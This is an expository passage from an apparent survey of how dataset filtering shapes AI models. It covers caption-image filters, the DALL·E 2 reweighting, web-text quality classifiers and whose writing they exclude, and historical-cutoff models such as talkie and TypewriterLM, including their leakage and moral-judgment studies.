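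Wang and colleagues' main experiment supports the second half of that explanation. They trained one model for a single pass over 100 billion unfiltered pairs and another for ten passes over a random tenth of them. Each category made up about the same share of both sets, but the larger set had more distinct examples of each. With the larger set, accuracy at naming the country in Dollar Street pictures rose from 35.9% to 41.7%, while accuracy on ImageNet rose only from 70.3% to 71.5%.

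Wang and colleagues found a result contrary to what the DataComp audit suggests. They tested whether models matched random ImageNet pictures more closely with the label "male" or "female". The model trained on random English pairs chose "male" 81% of the time, and the model trained on CLIP's selection chose it 64% of the time. Most ImageNet pictures are of animals and objects, so this measures a default preference between two words, not how well a model recognizes women. Still, a filter that lowers the share of women's faces in a dataset doesn't necessarily make every gender bias in the model worse.

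### Reweighting after a filter

A filter can also change how a model represents men and women when it targets something else. Before training its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022, OpenAI used classifiers to remove sexual and violent pictures. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company tested the filter by training two smaller generators, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the model trained on unfiltered data produced more images of men than of women, and the one trained on filtered data produced almost only images of men.

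OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggested two causes: the web may show women in sexualized contexts more often than men, and the classifiers may have been biased. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, about a later generator, gives similar explanations.

If "man" and "woman" had been equally common before filtering, the filter would have reduced "woman" from 50% to about 48% of their combined uses, which seems too little to explain why women nearly vanished from pictures of CEOs. The filter may have had a larger effect in some contexts than overall, or the generator may have amplified a small difference, but OpenAI didn't publish counts of the generated pictures.

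To correct the imbalance, OpenAI gave more weight in training to the kinds of picture that the filter had thinned out. It trained a classifier on equal numbers of images from the filtered and unfiltered datasets to guess which dataset an image came from. The weight of an image *x* is

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

OpenAI illustrates the problem with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. A filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs, leaving two thirds cats and one third dogs. For a picture of a dog, the classifier should estimate the probability of "unfiltered" as

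$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + 1/3} = 0.6$$

so the weight is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. For a cat the probability is about 0.43 and the weight is 0.75. Each dog now counts twice as much as each cat, which restores the original balance.

A perfect classifier would learn exactly which images the filter removes and give all the surviving images the same weight, so reweighting would correct nothing. OpenAI therefore used a linear probe on a small CLIP model, which could distinguish broad kinds of picture but not learn the filter's exact rule. As a result, reweighting can correct only for differences that CLIP's embeddings capture.

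After reweighting, the 14% drop for "woman" shrank to 1%, and the 6% drop for "man" became a 1% rise. When OpenAI trained the generator built on filtered data further with the new weights, its pictures came much closer to those of the unfiltered model on the examples where bias had grown. But reweighting is meant only to undo the filter's effect, not to correct biases the unfiltered model already had, such as favouring male CEOs. The model also has to learn more often from the same examples of a kind of picture when the filter has left few of them.

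### Keeping both benchmark scores and breadth

The simplest remedy is to change the text that the filter compares with each image. Nguyen and colleagues translated all the captions in a DataComp pool of 128 million pairs into English, then scored the pairs with a filter related to CLIP. ImageNet accuracy rose from 31.6% to 32.9%, and accuracy in GeoDE's worst region rose from 68.8% to 70.9%. Combining these pairs with those chosen by their original captions raised the figures to 33.6% and 72.5%. The improvement must have come largely from the different images that the filter selected after translation, because ImageNet accuracy fell to 30.4% when the researchers kept the images chosen by their original captions and only translated the text.

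This seems to conflict with *No Filter*, where adding global data lowered ImageNet scores. The amount of data may explain the difference. Google had far more English data than Nguyen and colleagues, whose best English-only set had just 16 million pairs after filtering. Their model therefore saw each pair about eight times, and new images from elsewhere helped more than further repeats.

Even with plentiful data, the conflict between the two kinds of test can be partly avoided. When Pouget and colleagues mixed English-only and translated global data in equal parts, the model scored 48.3% on landmarks, 4.5 points above the English-only model, and 69.7% on ImageNet, only 0.7 points below it. When they instead trained on global data first and switched to English for the last sixth of the run, the model matched the English-only model on ImageNet, but its landmark accuracy fell to 45.9%. The short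 final stage therefore removed more than half of the gain from global data.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues instead keep every pair. They train a CLIP model from scratch on the whole pool, then use it to find the 30% or 40% of pairs whose images and captions match best. These pairs count twice in the next round of training, while the others count once. The model then scores the pool again, so a pair it failed to match early on can rank higher later. On DataComp's smallest pool, this did better than training on all the data equally or only on pairs chosen by OpenAI's CLIP.

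Doubling the pairs that pass the filter changes the language mix much less than deleting the pairs that fail. With the retention rates from the DataComp audit, English pairs would get an average weight of 1.48 and other pairs about 1.20. The English share would rise from 35.5% to about 40%, compared with 57% under deletion. However, the experiment used only 11.5 million pairs, and the method may do less well in longer runs on larger pools.

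Developers can also directly increase the share of data from particular groups. Wang and colleagues took seven languages that together made up 0.8% of their data, including Swahili and Filipino, and raised each to 1%. At 100 billion pairs, accuracy at finding the right Swahili caption for an image rose from 20.5% to 34.2%, while ImageNet accuracy fell by only 0.3 points. Accuracy at naming the country rose by 4.5 points on GeoDE but fell by 1.1 points on Dollar Street.

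## Filtering web text for quality

A filter for captioned images can check whether the caption matches the picture. Web text has no paired image to check against, so language model developers need another way to judge its quality. Some have used lists of banned words, others have used collections of text they already trusted, and others have used ratings from another language model.

### Banned words and simple rules

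C4, a dataset that Google researchers made from Common Crawl, leaves out every page that contains a word from a fixed list. Whoever compiled the list therefore decided what counts as quality for this filter. Because the filter checks only for single words, it removes medical advice along with pornography if both contain a listed word.

Suppose that listed words make up a fraction *q* of the writing on some subject and turn up independently of each other. A page of *L* words then passes with probability

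$$k = (1-q)^L$$

If most writing uses a listed word once in 10,000 words, about 90% of 1,000-word pages contain none and pass the filter. If writing about sexual health uses one every 1,000 words, only 37% of its pages pass, and its share of the corpus falls from, say, 2% to 0.8%. For 4,000-word pages, the pass rates are 67% and 2%, so the filter removes nearly every long article on the subject. In practice, somewhat more pages would pass, because listed words tend to cluster on the same pages.

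People who describe themselves with a listed word have a high *q*. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2021 audit of C4 by Dodge and colleagues for the finding that such filters disproportionately exclude text by and about minority groups. The filters can also exclude scientific text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that C4's list rejected about half the pages in one test corpus because they discussed sexual selection, the part of evolutionary theory that deals with competition for mates. For comparison, C4's whole pipeline rejects 53% of ordinary Common Crawl pages that have passed language identification.

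Rules that only count words and symbols also favour some subjects. The best-known set, from DeepMind's 2021 language model Gopher, has requirements such as a minimum length and some common English words. *AboutMe* found that these rules removed 47% of pages from websites about women's fashion and 19% from websites about law. Many of the fashion pages consisted of product names and probably relied on pictures.

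Technical text fares even worse under these rules. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes collecting web pages on science, mathematics and code separately, and estimates that the Gopher rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in each domain, or about 1.8 trillion tokens in all. *CuraWeb* (2026) attributes these losses to thresholds that developers had set using general web text. Its pipeline drops five of the rules, adjusts three others and exempts pages about mathematics, science and code from all of them.

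### Classifiers trained on chosen text

For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to tell trusted text from ordinary web pages. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it from OpenAI's description. As good examples they used 80 million words each from Wikipedia, from a large collection of e-books and from OpenWebText, a dataset of pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. As bad examples they used 240 million words from a random sample of Common Crawl. The classifier learns a weight *w* for each word or short phrase and gives a page the score

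$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_i w_i x_i)}}$$

where *x_i* reflects how often phrase *i* appears on the page and *b* is a constant. On text it had not seen before, the rebuilt classifier identified the right source 92% of the time.

The people who wrote or selected the reference text implicitly define quality in this procedure, including Wikipedia's editors and Reddit's voters. In 2016, 71% of Reddit users were men, and 59% were between 18 and 29. Their choices were also concentrated on a few websites. In OpenWebText, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, with the BBC and the *Guardian* supplying the most.

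The DCLM filter is the same sort of classifier with different reference text. Its examples of good text are mostly conversations with GPT-4, plus answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Its standard of quality is therefore closer to a helpful reply than to an encyclopedia article, which may be why it increased the share of comment sections and forums while FineWeb-Edu's filter reduced it.

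### School newspapers

To find out whose writing the GPT-3 filter prefers, Gururangan and colleagues ran their copy of it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. They matched the schools with census data and other public records about the schools and their surroundings. The table shows how each factor changed a school's average score, on a scale from 0 to 100, with the other factors held constant:

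| Difference between two schools | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Entirely urban county instead of entirely rural | +6.9 |
| 10 points more local adults with a degree | +0.6 |
| Local home values twice as high | +1.0 |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 |
| Public instead of private | +1.5 |

Each effect is modest, but they add up. One school might have 250 students in an entirely rural county where 15% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. Another might have 2,000 students in an entirely urban county where 65% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000. The second school's articles would score nearly 15 points higher on average. Together, though, these factors explain only 14% of the variation between schools.

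The students' topics mattered more. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sports scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered an article's score by 5 points. The main comparison between schools did not account for topic, so some of wealthy urban schools' advantage could come from their students' choice of subjects, though their articles would still be more likely to pass the filter.

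Gururangan and colleagues also compared the filter with other judgments of quality:

- News sites that fact-checkers consider unreliable scored no differently from reliable ones.
- Essays from an English-language exam scored according to the question. Answers about whether advertisements exaggerate got 67 points more than answers to the baseline question, while essays with high grades from the examiners got only about 7.5 points more than those with low grades.
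- Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction and novels. They even scored lower than fan fiction.

A score that varies this much with subject and genre is a poor measure of how well someone writes. However, school newspapers are an unusual kind of text, and the researchers scored the articles but did not train a model on what the filter would have kept.

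### Who runs the websites

*AboutMe* covers a much wider range of people. It uses 10.3 million websites that have a page where the creators describe themselves, and takes one other page at random from each site. It extracts topics, locations and, for individuals, roles such as "teacher" or "mother" from the self-descriptions. It then scores the random pages with ten filters: five quality classifiers, the Gopher rules and four programs that identify English.

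Because developers use different thresholds, the researchers tested two extremes, keeping only the top 10% of pages or removing only the bottom 10%. With a copy of the GPT-3 filter, the strict threshold kept 27% of pages from news and media sites, so their share of the data would rise 2.7-fold. It kept 38% of pages by news correspondents and 37% by game developers. The lenient threshold removed 33% of pages by home inspectors and 24% by realtors, compared with 10% overall.

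Using only Wikipedia as the reference text changed whose pages were most likely to be kept. The strict threshold kept 33% of pages by sopranos and 32% by conductors, while the lenient one removed 20% of pages by dental assistants and by women who called themselves "momma". The quality classifiers gave slightly higher scores to pages by people in more prestigious jobs.

The pages a filter keeps depend on its scoring method as well as its reference text. The researchers also built a filter that scores a page by how well a simple language model trained on Wikipedia predicts it. This filter's average scores for the 50 topics correlated at only 0.38 with those of the classifier that used Wikipedia as its reference. Two developers could therefore both describe their standard as "text like Wikipedia" and keep quite different pages.

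Location mattered most for the programs that identify English. One program was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe. This was partly because 29% of the Eastern Asian websites belonged to a topic about industrial products, which scored badly everywhere. But Asian websites still had the lowest scores after the researchers controlled for topic. Some of these pages mixed English with another language, and others contained names of people, places or products that were misidentified as another language. A country's wealth had no significant relationship with its scores.

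Topic generally had a stronger effect on the quality classifiers than region or whether the creator was an individual. This agrees with the school newspaper results, where topic also mattered more than location. But the audit tested each filter alone, and a page in a real pipeline has to pass several.

### How filters change the mix of topics

FineWeb-Edu filters web pages for quality using a language model's ratings of their educational value. Its developers wrote the rating instructions and used Llama 3, a model from Meta, to apply them to a sample of pages. They then trained a much smaller model to reproduce Llama 3's ratings across the whole dataset.

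Wettig and colleagues built WebOrganizer to show what such filters do to a dataset. It labels each page with one of 24 topics, such as health or games, and one of 24 formats, such as news article or product page. The researchers wrote the definitions and revised them after checking how a large Llama model applied them. They then trained small classifiers to reproduce the large model's labels. On pages that the large model labeled with high confidence, the classifiers matched its topic label 93.5% of the time and its format label 91.8% of the time.

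Clustering the pages automatically, as Meta did with photographs, would have missed many differences in format. The clusters that Wettig and colleagues got from document embeddings mostly grouped pages by topic rather than format, so they would not reliably separate a research paper about diabetes from a forum thread about it.

The table gives the shares of more topics and formats before filtering and in the 15% of the text that each filter kept:

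| Topic or format | Before | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 15.8% | 8.4% |
| Health | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.6% |
| Politics | 7.9% | 8.5% | 12.4% |
| Entertainment | 8.1% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Sports and fitness | 7.3% | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| Games | 3.0% | 0.6% | 4.7% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |

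FineWeb-Edu's filter kept about 58% of the text on science and technology and 3% of the text on entertainment. Its developers wanted educational text, so the filter would be expected to favor science over celebrity news. But neither filter has a setting for each topic's share of the text, so the developers may not notice how much filtering has changed those shares.

WebOrganizer also lets developers set the shares. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 tiny models on different random mixtures, used the results to predict which mixture would score best on two benchmarks, and sampled pages to match it. Without a quality filter, this mixture raised a one-billion-parameter model's average accuracy across nine benchmarks from 51.6% to 54.6%, slightly above the 54.2% from FineWeb-Edu's filter alone. Combining the mixture with that filter gave 56.2%. Adding the mixture to DCLM's filter raised accuracy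 from 55.1% to 56.1%.

The combination fills a quota for each pair of topic and format with the highest-scoring pages in that pair. A gardening article is then ranked against other gardening articles rather than physics lectures. The quotas are also written down, so other people can see them and object.

However, the best quotas depend on the benchmark. For MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the predicted mixture was 26.3% science and technology. For HellaSwag, a test of predicting how descriptions of everyday activities continue, the science and technology share was only 2.3%, while home and hobbies rose from 5.9% to 16.5%.

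### Discarding the bad or copying the good

Critics of quality classifiers usually assume that filtering makes web text resemble the reference text, and so take on its authors' outlook. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) tested whether the filtered text does resemble the reference text. They filtered web text with several reference sets, including the pair used for DCLM, and trained 350-million-parameter models on the results.

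Stricter filtering generally improved accuracy on a benchmark of school science questions. The models got better at predicting the reference set only up to a point, then got worse, which suggests that stricter filtering did not keep making the text more like the reference set. With two of the reference sets, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference text less well than a model trained on unfiltered data. The only exception was when the benchmark itself served as the reference set.

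The reason lies in what the classifier learns. An ideal classifier gives page *x* the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where the two probabilities describe how likely the page is to occur in the reference set and on the web. The ranking depends only on their ratio. Pages score highest if they are much more common in the reference set than on the web, even if they aren't typical of the reference set. Here is an example with invented numbers:

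| Kind of page | Reference set | Web | Ratio | If the filter keeps 5% | If the filter keeps 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science explanations | 30% | 5% | 6 | 100% | 17% |
| Advice and personal stories | 50% | 25% | 2 | 0% | 83% |
| Everything else | 20% | 70% | 0.3 | 0% | 0% |

Both filters produce a different mix of text from the reference set. The strict filter keeps only science explanations, although half of the reference set is advice and personal stories. The looser filter admits advice and personal stories, but in the same ratio as on the web, with five times as much advice.

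Nait Saada and colleagues found the same pattern inside a real reference set, which they divided into tenths by classifier score. As filtering became stricter, models got better at predicting the highest-scoring tenth and sharply worse at predicting the lowest, which contains the trusted text that most resembles ordinary web pages. Models trained with a different method, which unlike classifier filtering reproduces the proportions of the reference set, predicted that set better. But when the reference was a general-purpose collection, they were less accurate on benchmarks.

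One paper concludes that quality filtering helps mainly by removing bad text at scale. In one of its experiments, a filter produced a reference set large enough to train on directly, and a model trained on that set reached 50.1% accuracy. A second classifier then used the set as its reference to select 1% of web text, and a model trained on that selection reached 53.8%.

Quality filters are not neutral, even though a filtered corpus is not just a larger version of the reference set, such as Wikipedia or GPT-4's conversations. The classifier defines bad text by contrast with that set, so an article from a rural school gets the same low score whether the classifier's developers see their task as selecting good text or removing bad text. A strict filter may distort the data more than copying the reference text would, because it exaggerates whatever distinguishes that text from the web.

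Nait Saada and colleagues also doubt that classifier scores measure quality in any general sense, and think they reflect similarity of style or subject. If the scores did measure general quality, we might expect a model trained on high-scoring text to predict low-scoring text better than a model trained on the low-scoring text itself, because clean examples are easier to learn from. The researchers didn't find this consistently with classifier scores. They found it mostly when they made "bad" text by scrambling the words of some documents.

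### Language models that write the training text

*Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) uses a language model to replace both the software that extracts text from web pages and the filters applied to that text. The model receives a page's raw code and a written specification of useful training data, and either turns the page into training text or discards it.

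The method kept 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM from the same pages. Models with up to 2.9 billion parameters trained on this text also predicted test text better, needing up to 12.9% fewer bits to encode each byte than models trained on either of two existing datasets. Running a large model on every web page would cost too much, so Liang trained three small models to imitate it in sequence. Their decisions to keep or discard a page matched the large model's 94.6% of the time. Filtering with them produced Atlantic-CC, a dataset of 17.1 trillion tokens.

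A written specification is easier to inspect than the weights of a classifier, because anyone can read its criteria and dispute them. But the language model still has to interpret words such as "useful", and its interpretation may vary with dialect or subject in ways the specification doesn't cover. Keeping more text excludes less overall, though some groups could still lose much more than others. The 94.6% agreement doesn't rule this out, because if a group wrote 1% of all pages, the small models could reverse every decision about its pages and lose only one percentage point of agreement.

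Prediction scores don't show which writers or subjects the method favours. Liang has released the code and models, so other researchers could run them on the school newspapers or on the websites from *AboutMe* and compare retention rates with those of older filters.

Detailed labels would help researchers check which concepts a quality filter keeps or removes. *The FineWeb Concept Atlas* (Monson, 2026) describes a version of part of FineWeb-Edu whose passages are labeled using a list of 16,790 concepts, which cover content, tone, purpose and the people or things mentioned. Researchers can use these labels to count how often a concept appears in 10 billion tokens of filtered text. To calculate retention rates, they would also need the same labels for the text that the filter rejected.

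### Models trained on filtered text

None of the three audits trained a model, so they can't show whether a model's categories end up representing home inspectors or rural teenagers less well. Wettig and colleagues and Nait Saada and colleagues did train models on differently filtered text, but they measured benchmark accuracy and text prediction, not how the models group people or things. The experiments that swapped genders in training text measured a change in bias, but they didn't test a quality filter.

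The closest thing to a measurement comes from Wettig and colleagues, who tested their models' perplexity on web text that had not been filtered for quality. A perplexity of 12 means that predicting the next token is about as hard as guessing among 12 equally likely tokens. Perplexity was 12.1 for a model trained on a random sample, 14.0 for one trained on data selected with DCLM's filter, and 14.7 for one trained with FineWeb-Edu's. Both filters made models worse at predicting ordinary web writing, even though they raised the average benchmark score.

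The change in topics and formats accounts for only part of this increase in perplexity. The model trained on random pages with FineWeb-Edu's topic and format shares had a perplexity of only 12.9, so most of the increase must come from which pages the filter chose within each topic and format. A developer who restored the original topic shares would probably still have a model less familiar with how most people write about those topics.

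Results on individual benchmarks hint that filtering can reduce a model's everyday knowledge. FineWeb-Edu's filter raised accuracy on easy school science questions from 62.2% to 71.9%, but lowered it from 57.5% to 56.0% on HellaSwag and from 49.9% to 47.9% on Social IQa, a test about people's motives and reactions. The filter had removed most of the text about family, friends and relationships, which may explain the lower Social IQa score, but the evidence is mixed. DCLM's filter kept nearly the original share of that text, and its model scored 50.7%. But when Wettig and colleagues changed only the mix of topics and slightly increased the share of text about relationships, accuracy also fell, to 47.8%. A difference of two points between models this small could also be noise.

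## Training only on text from the past

Quality filters make some kinds of writing rarer but seldom remove a subject altogether, so their effect on a model's categories is hard to see. Filtering by date is much more drastic. Keeping only text from before 1931 removes all writing about the United Nations and nearly a century of argument about marriage, race and punishment.

The largest such model with a matched modern counterpart is talkie, described in *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026). It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The training text stops at the end of 1930 because US copyright has expired on works up to that date.

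*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters whose training text stops at 1913, the year before the First World War began. That text contains about 54 billion tokens, 97.7% of them from books in Harvard's library collections. Ranke-4B, from a team of economic historians, is a family of models with 4 billion parameters each, trained on 80 billion tokens of text with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946.

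### A twin instead of a role-play

Asking a modern model to answer like someone from 1930 would be much cheaper than training a model only on old text, but Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs*, an essay by Ranke-4B's developers, that no prompt can fully remove a model's knowledge of what happened next. Role-play also tends towards caricature, so the answers mostly show how a modern model represents the past. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that recent commercial models put "thee" and "thou" into nineteenth-century dialogue where they don't belong, and made female characters exaggeratedly pious.

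Levine and colleagues trained a twin of talkie on FineWeb, a filtered collection of modern web pages, to allow a better comparison. The two models have the same architecture and were trained with the same amount of computation, so differences between them should come mainly from the training text. However, the texts differ in more than date, since talkie was trained on scanned print and its twin on web pages, which include kinds of writing that had no equivalent in 1930.

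The modern twin did better on standard benchmarks. Leaving out questions that would be anachronistic in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models were similar at core language understanding and arithmetic.

### Surprise at later events

The commonest test of a cutoff measures how surprising a model finds a text:

$$\text{bits per byte} = -\frac{\log_2 p(\text{text})}{\text{length in bytes}}$$

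where *p* is the probability that the model gives the text, and a byte is roughly one letter. Each extra bit per byte means that the model considers each letter half as likely on average. Luo and colleagues ran this test on descriptions of 2,344 historical events. TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 bits per byte on events up to its cutoff and 1.60 on later ones, while a modern model's scores stayed fairly flat over time.

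*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) compared individual older and newer words by placing them in matched sentences. The largest of three models trained on Polish text up to 1918 needed about 3.1 more bits per byte to encode the newer words, which means it assigned each byte a probability nearly nine times lower. Modern Polish models showed no such gap.

These results confirm that the filter worked, but almost any model would assign low probability to events missing from its training text. An experiment on classical Chinese is more informative about data curation because it changed only a small part of the training text. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained one model on books classified as written before 1840, and another on the same books plus 34.3 million characters of later material, mostly court records, which enlarged the corpus by 2.7%.

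Liu then tested both models on histories that were in neither training corpus. Events up to the 1810s were almost equally surprising to both models, differing by at most 2% in any decade. Events of the 1820s were 7% more surprising to the model trained without the later records, and those of the decades from the 1840s onward were 10% to 20% more surprising. The difference appears before 1840 because the court records in the smaller corpus end in 1820, and officials compiled those of the next reign only in 1856. The test histories draw heavily on such records, so the result measures how well the corpus covers each decade, not how well the model understands it.

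### Trains, coaches and matches

Evidence about particular categories is mostly anecdotal. Luo and colleagues asked TypewriterLM to define nine words whose meanings changed during industrialization. It associated "train" and "gear" with railways, and defined a wheel as a disk turned by a locomotive. But it still defined a coach as a vehicle drawn by two horses, and "matches" only as the act of matching. Matches for lighting fires appeared well before the 1913 cutoff, so the cutoff can't explain the omission, and another prompt might have produced that meaning.

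Liu gives an example of how leaked text can change a category. "Fire-wheel carriage" was a mid-nineteenth-century Chinese term for a train. A model trained on a badly dated corpus continued the phrase with "what is now called a train". A model trained on the corrected corpus wrote that the carriage got its name from the force of fire. Without the category, it made up a plausible explanation from the parts of the word. Liu chose this example from 14 prompts as an illustration, and the two training sets differed in other ways too. For example, a quarter of the badly dated corpus was arithmetic exercises.

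A model can sometimes work with a kind of thing that its training text never mentioned. When Levine and colleagues gave talkie examples of Python programs, it wrote a correct decoder for a simple cipher by changing a plus sign to a minus sign in the encoding program. They take this as evidence that the model understands inverse functions. The evidence is slight, because all the correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples.

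Kocur warns that the Polish models produce antisemitic statements, and the talkie and TypewriterLM developers also warn of offensive output. They give no measurements of how often this happens or how the models group people. The talkie and TypewriterLM developers also report no tests of how their models classify illnesses.

### Moral questions

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) compared moral judgments by talkie and GPT-5.5, a modern model from OpenAI. They turned 12 old survey questions into unfinished sentences, such as one about a wife who takes paid work although her husband earns enough for both of them. Other topics included contraception, the death penalty, spanking, interracial marriage and women in high political office. Each model completed the sentences with a verdict and a reason.

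The models gave opposite answers to 10 of the 12 questions. For example, talkie's answers described interracial marriage as unsuccessful because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage", and spanking as justifiable because it prevents a child from doing worse.

There are several reasons not to attribute all ten disagreements to the date of the training text:

- Yakura and colleagues deliberately chose contested topics, and took four of the questions from a pool on which US opinion had moved a great deal.
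- In 94 of 300 initial attempts, GPT-5.5 did not take a side, so the researchers made it choose one.
- The verdicts on spanking and euthanasia were divided, and the researchers had to select a single answer for the comparison.
- GPT-5.5 also differs from talkie in size, style and post-training.

Yakura and colleagues note that talkie's web-trained twin would be a closer comparison. Giving the twin the same 12 sentences would be an easy way to find out how much of the disagreement comes from the pretraining text.

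It is also unclear whether talkie's verdicts match public opinion in 1930. They agreed with the majority in old Gallup polls on five of eight questions, and random guessing would do at least that well 36% of the time. The polls date from the mid-1930s to the 1960s, since there were none before the cutoff.

The study's main finding is that, among its 240 human participants, those who had interacted with talkie gave lower ratings for how much people a century ago valued kindness and honesty. This shows that talkie's answers can change people's view of the past, but not that the answers are accurate.

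Yakura and colleagues set out four conditions for drawing valid conclusions from such experiments, which also apply when researchers compare models:

- Researchers must know what the corpus contains, so that they don't mistake surviving print for what people believed.
- The cutoff must hold for the whole system that people use, including its prompts and post-training.
- Researchers must report how they chose the questions and answers. For instance, talkie took a sentence about ending a pregnancy to be about childbirth until they added the word "deliberately".
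- Researchers must state what the comparison model has in common with the historical one and what it doesn't.

### Representing a period

Chronologic, the benchmark by Underwood and colleagues, does include talkie's twin. It has 866 questions based on 187 English texts from 1831 to 1930. Each specifies a context, such as an American encyclopedia of 1897. One way of scoring checks whether a model gives the real historical answer a higher probability than several wrong or anachronistic ones. The table shows how often it did, along with the Brier score, which measures the error in the probabilities and is better when lower:

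| Model | Missing text | Writing in context | Knowledge and inference | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% | 0.1574 |
| talkie's web-trained twin | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% | 0.1627 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6% | 9.5% | 37.0% | 0.1628 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, further trained on period text | 36.2% | 14.9% | 34.4% | 0.1601 |

Training on old text clearly helps, but much of the advantage may come from style. Underwood and colleagues point out that modern models can score below chance because the authentic answers are long and sound old-fashioned. Further training on period text raised Qwen's score on missing text from 8.6% to 36.2%, close to talkie's, although Qwen had already learned from modern text. The same training slightly lowered its score on knowledge and inference.

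Luo and colleagues measured the effects of subject and style separately on HellaSwag, the test about everyday activities. Removing questions about modern topics hardly changed TypewriterLM's accuracy. Rewriting the remaining questions in older prose raised its accuracy from 36.2% to 40.0% but lowered that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, from 66.2% to 54.0%.

talkie may also have read some of Chronologic's answers. Underwood and colleagues drew many of their texts from a collection of digitized books by the Institutional Data Initiative, whose work talkie's developers also used. They checked four modern models for memorized text and found none, but they didn't check talkie.

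When models had to write their own answers, the ranking reversed. The post-trained version of talkie scored 6.3 out of 100 on missing text, 32.9 on writing in context and 22.6 on knowledge and inference, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 93.0, 71.4 and 96.1. GPT-6 Astra also matched the style of a requested date more closely, with an average error of 4 years against talkie's 12.6. Training on a century of text doesn't automatically teach a model to distinguish the style of 1840 from that of 1920. A capable model that knows what came later is currently better at producing one convincing answer than a model that doesn't.

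### Later text that slips through

Dating old text is difficult. Liu's first attempt assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This rule matched the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty, which ended in 557. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 to a US government series on mineral resources. The catalogue had dated later volumes to 1882, the year the series began.

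Levine and colleagues used a classifier to remove documents with anachronistic phrases, but an earlier version of talkie still identified Franklin Roosevelt as the president in 1936. The current version can also produce some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

A low leakage rate in a model's answers is only weak evidence that its training data contained no later text. One post-trained version of TypewriterLM showed knowledge of 0.6% of the events after its cutoff, but of only 20.3% of those before it. A model that recalls so few earlier events could have been trained on plenty of later text without its answers showing it. Luo and colleagues add that later social values would be even harder to detect than later facts, which is a particular problem for moral comparisons.

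### Bad scans and missing writers

In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on conventionally scanned text learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning of the scanned text raised that figure to about 70%. Newer transcription software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts. If scanning turns a rare word into several misspellings, the model gets fewer usable examples of it, so an apparent gap in a period's knowledge may be the result of scanning errors.

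Cleaning the scans also changes what the corpus contains. Kocur's pipeline deletes lines in which fewer than 55% of the words are alphabetic. These lines held 52% of all the digits in the text, so the models were trained on fewer tables and price lists.

Archives mostly hold writing by people who were literate, could publish and had their work kept. Harvard's books are a particularly narrow source for TypewriterLM. Underwood and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark also favours elite writing, so it may not reveal this bias. Filtering by date can make the bias worse. Liu had to exclude 825 books that could not be dated, which removed more from poorly documented kinds of writing than from others.

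Historical corpora are also small. TypewriterLM's 54 billion tokens are less than 1% of the 15.1 trillion used to pretrain the largest K2-Horizon model, so TypewriterLM may lack a category simply because its corpus contains too few examples. In talkie's case, the twin controls for the amount of training but not for the quality of the text.

### Modern models in post-training

Post-training can introduce modern conventions into a model pretrained only on old text. Levine and colleagues first trained talkie on questions and answers based on etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old reference books. They then trained it to give answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern model from Anthropic, rated highly. Finally, they trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. An earlier version answered in the numbered lists typical of web articles after this process.

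Luo and colleagues were stricter. They required every word in TypewriterLM's training answers, except function words such as "the", to come from a passage written before 1914. But modern models still wrote some of the questions and helped choose which examples to keep.

Yakura and colleagues describe the version of talkie they tested as instruction-tuned in one place and as having no instruction tuning in another. If it was instruction-tuned, Claude's preferences may have influenced the moral verdicts. The Chronologic comparison between talkie and its twin avoids this problem because it used the base version of each model.

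## Removing duplicates

Deduplication removes a document because the dataset already contains an identical or very similar one, whereas a date filter checks each document separately. How much a category loses to deduplication therefore depends on how often people and machines have copied its examples. If a topic makes up 10% of a dataset in which every page on that topic appears five times and all other pages are unique, removing the extra copies cuts the topic's share to about 2.2%.

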